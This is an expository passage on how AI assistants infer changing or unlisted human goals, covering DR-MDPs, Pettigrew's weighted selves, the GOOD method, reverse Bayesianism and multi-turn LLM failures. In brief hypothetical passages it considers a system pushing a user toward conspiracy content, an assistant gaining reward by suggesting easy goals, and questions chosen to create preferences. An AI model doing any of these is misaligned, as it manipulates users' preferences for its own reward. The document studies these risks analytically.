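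On this view, the person's underlying tastes never change, and many later economists preferred such explanations. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that assuming different tastes had explained no significant behaviour. This kind of explanation doesn't fit Bob, because his two selves disagree about the same content at the same time, not about how long to wait for it. Binding himself in advance wouldn't settle the matter either, because influenced Bob could bind himself too. An AI system can keep to a long plan more easily than a person can, as long as nobody switches it off, so it matters more whose plan it follows.

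Parfit asked in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) whether past desires still give someone a reason to act. He imagined that when he was young he had most wanted to be a poet, whether or not he would still want this later. Now that the desire has gone, it seems hard to believe he has a reason to write poems. But if a person should care equally about all parts of their life, it is hard to explain why future desires should count and past ones shouldn't. Parfit used such cases to challenge the theory that rationality requires people to do what is best for their lives as a whole, and took seriously the alternative that they should act on their present aims.

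One objection to relying only on present aims is that people sometimes want their earlier wishes to bind them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must order the food if only her present aims count, so Alice had no way to get the help she first asked for. But if her earlier request always takes priority, she can never change her mind.

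In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that people maximise a weighted average of the utilities of all their selves. Suppose we give natural Bob a weight of $w$ and influenced Bob a weight of $1-w$, and let both judge every step. Pushing is then worth $100-200w$ per step and leaving him alone is worth $110w-100$, so the system should push if $w$ is below about 0.65. It pushes with equal weights because influenced Bob prefers pushing by 200 per step, while natural Bob prefers being left alone by only 110.

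This approach makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to set the weights. Carroll and colleagues also worry that plans may again be inconsistent if the weights are reassessed at every decision. Suppose Bob gives his natural self a weight of 0.7 today, but would lower it to 0.5 after a single accidental push. He would plan to avoid conspiracy content, then abandon the plan after the push. A system that could cause such an accident would change both Bob's preferences and the weights meant to protect him.

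### Telling a change of mind from noise

Two later papers address questions that the DR-MDP leaves to the modeller. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines whether a person's goal has changed at all, by giving participants the same moral scenarios in several sessions and measuring how often their answers changed. Participants changed in different ways, and some came to consider fewer factors in their decisions.

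The cause of a change in someone's answers determines which answers the agent should rely on. Suppose someone approves of a decision in eight of the first ten sessions and in two of the last ten. If the goal is fixed and the answers are noisy, the agent should use all twenty, which are evenly split. If the person has changed their mind, it should rely on the recent answers. If they have grown tired and stopped thinking carefully, the early answers are better evidence. The answers may fit all three explanations, so the designer may have to add an assumption about which changes to respect, as with separating goals from mistakes.

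Carroll and colleagues face a similar problem in deciding what belongs in $\theta$. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants breakfast, but it would be odd to say their goal had changed. A modeller can put hunger into the world state instead. Someone who changes their mind after learning a fact has new beliefs, which a modeller could also represent separately. In practice, methods that learn rewards from behaviour mix goals, beliefs and states like hunger together.

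*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences exist at several levels, so it may be unclear which level an AI system should follow. For example, Alice may want fast food but also wish she didn't. A DR-MDP can represent the second wish only indirectly, because its reward functions score actions and states of the world, not changes from one $\theta$ to another. Bob's reward function can therefore penalize showing him conspiracy content, but not his becoming someone who likes it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions score such changes directly.

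*Constructive Alignment* also points out that if people form their preferences while interacting with a system, the system helps produce the evidence it is meant to learn from. Bob had a settled opinion of conspiracy content before the first push, but a user who has never thought about a subject may have no earlier preference for the system to respect, and their first opinion may depend on what the system shows them.

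## A grocery-shopping assistant: when the possible goals cannot be listed in advance

A customer asks a shopping assistant to "buy cake ingredients". After a few questions, she says she wants a vanilla cake for 12 people. When the assistant asks whether it should consider anything else, she adds that it shouldn't buy dairy. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, use this example to introduce assistants whose designers can't list the possible goals in advance. The building assistant had more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, but they could in principle be listed, because each was a way of filling the same 1,100 cells with blocks. A shopper's goals can involve allergies, brands, what is already in the kitchen or, for one simulated customer in the paper's experiments, a tarot reading.

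### Unknown objects and unknown goals

The shop's shelves raise a similar difficulty, because an ordinary POMDP requires the modeller to specify every item the shop might stock. Siddharth Srivastava and colleagues removed this requirement in 2013 with the open-universe POMDP, in which the number of objects is unknown. Its state is a pair $(s_t,\{x_t^i\})$. In the shopping problem, $s_t$ is the contents of the cart, and each $x_t^i$ describes an item and whether it is in stock. The agent's belief covers how many items there are, what they are and which of them it can buy.

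Ma and colleagues do the same for goals. The state of an open-universe assistance game is a pair $(s_t,G_t)$, where $G_t$ is the set of goals the person has at time $t$. As in assistance games with a listed goal set, only the person knows the goals. The transition function

$$T\big((s_t,G_t),a_t,(s_{t+1},G_{t+1})\big)$$

gives the probability of the next world state and the next set of goals, so goals can appear, change or disappear. In the cake example, $G_t$ starts with one vague goal, which the customer replaces with "vanilla cake for 12" before adding "no dairy". Later goals might name particular brands, and a goal to buy an item disappears once the item is in the cart.

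The reward is the number of current goals that the world state satisfies:

$$r(s,G)=\sum_{g\in G}\mathbf 1[s\in S_g],$$

where $S_g$ is the set of states that satisfy goal $g$. This gives every goal the same weight, so the reward depends on how someone divides up the customer's wishes. Suppose one cart makes a vanilla cake for 12 with butter, and another makes a dairy-free chocolate cake for six. With the goals "vanilla cake for 12" and "no dairy", each cart scores 1. If "vanilla cake" and "enough for 12" are separate goals, the butter cake wins by 2 to 1, even if the customer is allergic to milk.

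The count also rises when the customer acquires a goal that is easy to satisfy. An assistant that maximised this reward could suggest avoiding peanuts to someone who had never thought of buying any, and gain a point for a cart that already had no peanuts. Ma and colleagues' program doesn't maximise this reward directly, so their experiments don't test for this.

Given a prior over all possible sets of goals, the transition probabilities and a model of the customer, the assistant would face another POMDP and could keep a joint belief. A prior can spread probability over infinitely many goals, so their number doesn't rule this out. But nobody knows how to write a sensible prior over everything a customer might want. Ma and colleagues point out that a set of natural-language descriptions could in principle represent any goal, but the set would be too large for an agent to track an explicit,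 interpretable belief over it.

Ma and colleagues' assistant works with a short list of candidate goals that changes during the conversation. It has no complete prior to update, so the guarantees for the joint belief don't apply. The researchers don't claim that their method is optimal or that it converges to the right goals.

### Proposing goals and ranking them

The method, GOOD ("goals from open-ended dialogue"), uses language models for every step. Each candidate is a list of up to eight goals, such as "vanilla cake, serves 12, no dairy". After each round of conversation, a language model reads the transcript and the existing candidates and proposes new candidates. These can include goals that the customer may have but hasn't mentioned. GOOD then removes candidates that have become irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive.

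Ma and colleagues tested two ways to rank the rest. One is to ask a language model which candidate is most likely. The other is to ask it to compare candidates in pairs, using a random 30% of the possible pairs. If it prefers one candidate, the program adds 2 to that candidate's wins and 2 to the other's losses. If it considers both likely, each gets 1 win, and if it considers both unlikely, each gets 1 loss. The program describes a candidate with $w$ wins and $l$ losses by a Beta$(w+1,\,l+1)$ distribution, whose mean is

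$$\frac{w+1}{w+l+2}.$$

By default, the program considers a candidate likely enough to act on when this mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. A candidate that has won three comparisons outright and lost none has a mean of 0.875 and a variance of 0.012, so it qualifies. A candidate with one outright loss needs eight outright wins to qualify. The program drops any candidate whose losses reach five.

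Finally, a language model chooses what to do, given the likely and uncertain candidates. It can search the shop's inventory, change the cart, ask another question, check the cart with the customer or buy the items in it.

The Beta distribution also described what the coffee-buying agent learned from its scores, but every one of those scores came from the office. In GOOD, each comparison is another judgement by a language model about the same conversation, so more comparisons reduce the variance even if the customer has said nothing new. A mean of 0.875 therefore estimates how often a candidate wins comparisons, which may be quite different from the probability that the customer wants what is on it.

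### When the right answer is missing

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. In one version, the candidates were four rephrasings of each of the five answers, so the right answer was always present. In the other, a language model generated ten candidates from the question, so the right answer might be missing. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, with a range where they tried two models.

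| Method | Right answer always present | Candidates generated |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairwise comparison** | 100% | 33.3% |
| **Ask for the most likely candidate** | 58.9–63.3% | 32.2–34.4% |
| **Ask for probabilities of all candidates** | 55.6–61.1% | 26.7–33.3% |
| **Answer directly from the question** | – | 36.7% |
| **Answer from a summary of the question** | – | 33.3% |

Pairwise comparison was much better than the other methods when the right answer was on the list, but it had no advantage when the program had to generate the list. With only 30 questions, the differences in the last column are too small to mean much.

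The chance of success in the second version is

$$\Pr(\text{correct})=\Pr(\text{listed})\times\Pr(\text{ranked first}\mid\text{listed}).$$

If ranking worked as well there as in the first version, the right answer was on the list only about a third of the time. But the generated candidates may have been harder to compare, in which case the right answer was listed more often. Even with perfect ranking, accuracy can't exceed the share of questions whose right answer is on the list. The questions weren't about what someone wanted, so the test doesn't show how often GOOD misses a customer's goal.

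A missing goal effectively has probability zero, like the goals the robots' designers left out in the off-switch examples. Unlike a fixed list, GOOD can add the goal in a later round, and its language model can rate both candidates in a pair as unlikely, which Bayes' rule alone cannot do. But GOOD still depends on the language model proposing the right goal or the customer mentioning it.

### A short list with a prior behind it

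A short list of candidates doesn't by itself prevent Bayesian inference. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses it. The word can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allow, which leaves 145 to 807 words depending on the blocks. The prior is based on how common each word is.

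Their model doesn't consider all these words. If it sees "i" placed on top of "nk", it may propose "pink". If the player then puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone spelling it would have no reason to cover the "p". The model gives each newly proposed word $g$ the weight

$$\frac{P(g,\text{plans, states and actions so far})}{Q(g\mid\text{latest state and action})},$$

where $P$ combines the prior with how well the word explains the player's actions, and $Q$ is the probability of proposing it. Suppose two words explain the actions equally well and have the same prior, but the model proposes one four times as often. Dividing by $Q$ gives each of those proposals a quarter of the weight, so the two words have equal total weight on average.

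Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the model with the guesses of 100 people in 16 games. The model matched those guesses slightly better than exact inference over every word did. It was about as accurate as exact inference but considered far fewer words. GOOD can't correct its proposals in this way because it has no prior over goals to supply $P$. If its language model keeps proposing ordinary cakes, the ranking step doesn't correct for how often they appear.

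### Shopping, household and coding tests

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on ten profiles each for shopping, a simulated household robot and writing Python functions, plus five based on real software problems. A language model played each person, such as Zoe, a busy marketing manager who is allergic to nuts and likes lemon drizzle cake. The baseline assistants kept no list of goals and chose actions from the whole conversation or a summary of it.

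In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat the baselines on the final task, at a slightly higher cost per round. The differences were larger for the robot and coding tasks than for shopping, where many carts were acceptable. GOOD usually held longer conversations, so some of its advantage may come from asking more questions.

Language models did the scoring in the main experiments. To check them, Ma and colleagues asked people to score a smaller set of results, with these averages as percentages of the maximum:

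| | Shopping cart: people | Shopping cart: language model | Robot actions: people | Robot actions: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole conversation, no goal list** | 65 | 76 | 44 | 29 |
| **GOOD, most likely candidate** | 77 | 84 | 62 | 48 |
| **GOOD, pairwise comparison** | 75 | 82 | 63 | 76 |

The best evidence for GOOD is that people and language models both preferred it to the baseline. Ma and colleagues report correlations between the human and language-model scores of 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the robot. But each correlation is calculated from only three pairs of average scores, so it is weak evidence about whether a language model would score an individual result as a person would.

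The scoring rules give a cart for Zoe up to 4 points for required ingredients, 3 for useful and optional extras, and 3 for containing nothing forbidden. One forbidden item reduces the last part from 3 points to 0.9. A cart with all the required ingredients, all the extras and a packet of almonds therefore scores 7.9, which rounds to 8 out of 10, even though she is allergic to almonds.

GOOD scored especially well on interpretability, which measures how clearly one can trace an action to the assistant's reasoning about goals. Under the scoring instructions, a lack of explicit goal reasoning counts as a failure, so the baselines lose points by design, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The score shows that GOOD displays its goals, but it doesn't show that people find the display useful or that the goals are right.

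Each simulated person had a fixed written profile and was instructed not to reveal their preferences too quickly, so when Zoe mentioned nuts in a later round, she was disclosing a goal she had from the start. The experiments therefore tested whether an assistant could discover existing goals, not how it would handle someone whose goals were still forming.

### Adding a possibility that nobody had considered

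When a customer mentions something new to the assistant, ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't work, because the assistant has no prior probability to update. Philosophers and economists call becoming aware of a new possibility "growing awareness". In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) derive a rule for it from assumptions about how people choose. One assumption is that becoming aware of new options doesn't change how people rank the gambles they already knew about. Under the rule, the agent assigns some probability to the new possibility and keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones.

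Suppose the assistant gives vanilla cake a probability of 0.6, chocolate 0.3 and lemon 0.1. It then realises that the customer might want carrot cake, and gives that a probability of 0.2. Multiplying the old probabilities by 0.8 gives

| | Vanilla | Chocolate | Lemon | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
| **After** | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

and the first three are still in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1.

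Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine the 0.2 probability of carrot cake, and the assistant's decision may depend on it. If buying for the right cake has a reward of 10 and buying for the wrong one has a reward of −10, buying for vanilla had an expected reward of 2 before the change and has −0.4 after it, so the assistant should now ask or wait. If it had given carrot cake a probability below one sixth, buying for vanilla would still be better than doing nothing.

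Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), argue that rationality doesn't generally require keeping the old ratios. The shopping problem shows how a new possibility can affect the old ones unequally. Suppose the assistant's model didn't include the possibility that a customer avoids dairy, and the assistant now adds it with probability 0.25. The shop's dairy-free cake mixes come only in chocolate and lemon. If the assistant assigns these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for a customer who avoids dairy, its new probability for vanilla is $0.75\times0.6=0.45$. For chocolate it is $0.75\times0.3+0.25\times0.9=0.45$. Vanilla was twice as likely as chocolate, and now they are equally likely, although the customer hasn't said anything about dairy.

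A defender of the rule could reply that the old probabilities applied only to customers who eat dairy, and that the ratios between them haven't changed. But the assistant had no concept of such customers when it formed those probabilities, so it is unclear whether they applied only to those customers or to everyone. Steele and Stefánsson argue that growing awareness makes it unclear in this way which commitments are old and which are new, so there is no general sense in which an agent can change its beliefs as little as possible.

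Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by separating two steps. The agent first revises its set of possibilities, including how the old ones correspond to the new ones, and then assigns probabilities. A rule about keeping ratios belongs to the second step, so one can't judge it until the first is settled. A discovery may also rule out some of the old possibilities, which leaves fewer ratios to keep than the original rule assumed. For example, the assistant might learn of a new cake and also that the shop no longer sells lemons. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to such cases.

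An agent could prepare for surprises by reserving some probability for "something else". GOOD always keeps a placeholder goal for this, which its language model can select when every other candidate seems unlikely. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover things they can't yet describe, and who assign a probability and a utility to such discoveries.

It is hard to choose a utility for a goal that a shopping assistant lists only as "something else". Suppose the assistant gives vanilla cake a probability of 0.9 and "something else" 0.1. If "something else" means chocolate cake, buying ingredients for vanilla has an expected reward of $9-1=8$. If it means the customer has a severe allergy, and the wrong ingredients have a reward of −1,000, the expected reward is −91. Applying Bayes' rule also requires the probability that the customer would ask for no dairy if she wanted something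 else, which can't be derived from a goal with no description. Including "something else" allows for an incomplete list, but someone still has to decide how much caution that justifies.

### Discovering a preference or creating one

So far, growing awareness has meant that the assistant learns of a goal the customer might already have. In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. Some of the evidence comes from gambling experiments he began with Sarah Lichtenstein. Many people who choose a gamble with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize put a higher price on the second gamble when they have to price both. If they were reporting a preference they already had, choosing and pricing should give the same ranking.

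The customer who asked for no dairy may have had that preference all along, or formed it when the assistant asked for further considerations. Suppose that 60% of customers ask for no dairy if the assistant mentions health, and 20% if it mentions taste. If customers already had their preferences, at least one question is producing wrong answers, and the assistant needs a better model of how people respond. If they form their preferences in response to the question, both sets of answers may be sincere. The assistant then helps determine the goal by choosing the question, so its learning process is riggable, like that of the child who could choose which parent to ask.

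Asking the same customer both questions might not show which account is right, because she may stick to her first answer. Putting each question to a different group would show that the wording matters, but not whether each person already had a preference. An open-universe assistance game can represent either account. If the customer always wanted to avoid dairy, that goal was in $G_t$ from the start, and if she formed the preference when asked, the transition function added it. The modeller has to choose between the accounts, and under the second must also decide whether an assistant may choose questions based on the goals they will create.

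### Language models that settle on a goal too early

A language model can also handle an unclear request by guessing what the user wants and carrying on. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when users reveal a task in pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages explain that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, and must then abandon that answer to reach the correct answer of five hours.

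In more than 200,000 simulated conversations covering six kinds of task, 15 models scored 39% lower on average when the information arrived in pieces than when it came in one complete instruction. GPT-4.1's score for writing database queries, for example, fell from 93 to 46. When the models got the same pieces together in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem.

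Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best results on each task fell by 16% on average, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues found that models often filled in missing details with assumptions, gave a full answer too soon and then relied on that answer even after new information contradicted it. At each turn, repeating everything the user had said so far raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks only from 59 to 65, compared with 93 when it received the complete instruction at the start. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the drop may be different for current ones.

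*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers another explanation. It argues that an early guess isn't necessarily a mistake, because it gives the user something to correct. The simulated users in the earlier study didn't point out wrong assumptions. When an added step rewrote the user's messages to make the intention clearer, the models recovered much of their performance.

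Laban and colleagues think their simulation underestimates the problem, because the simulated users always supplied all the necessary information by the end and rarely behaved unexpectedly. Both reasons are plausible. Someone who wants a vanilla cake will probably object if the assistant starts buying cocoa, but may not notice that it has assumed a cake for six. A tentative guess is useful only to the extent that people catch such assumptions, and simulated users can't show how often real people do.
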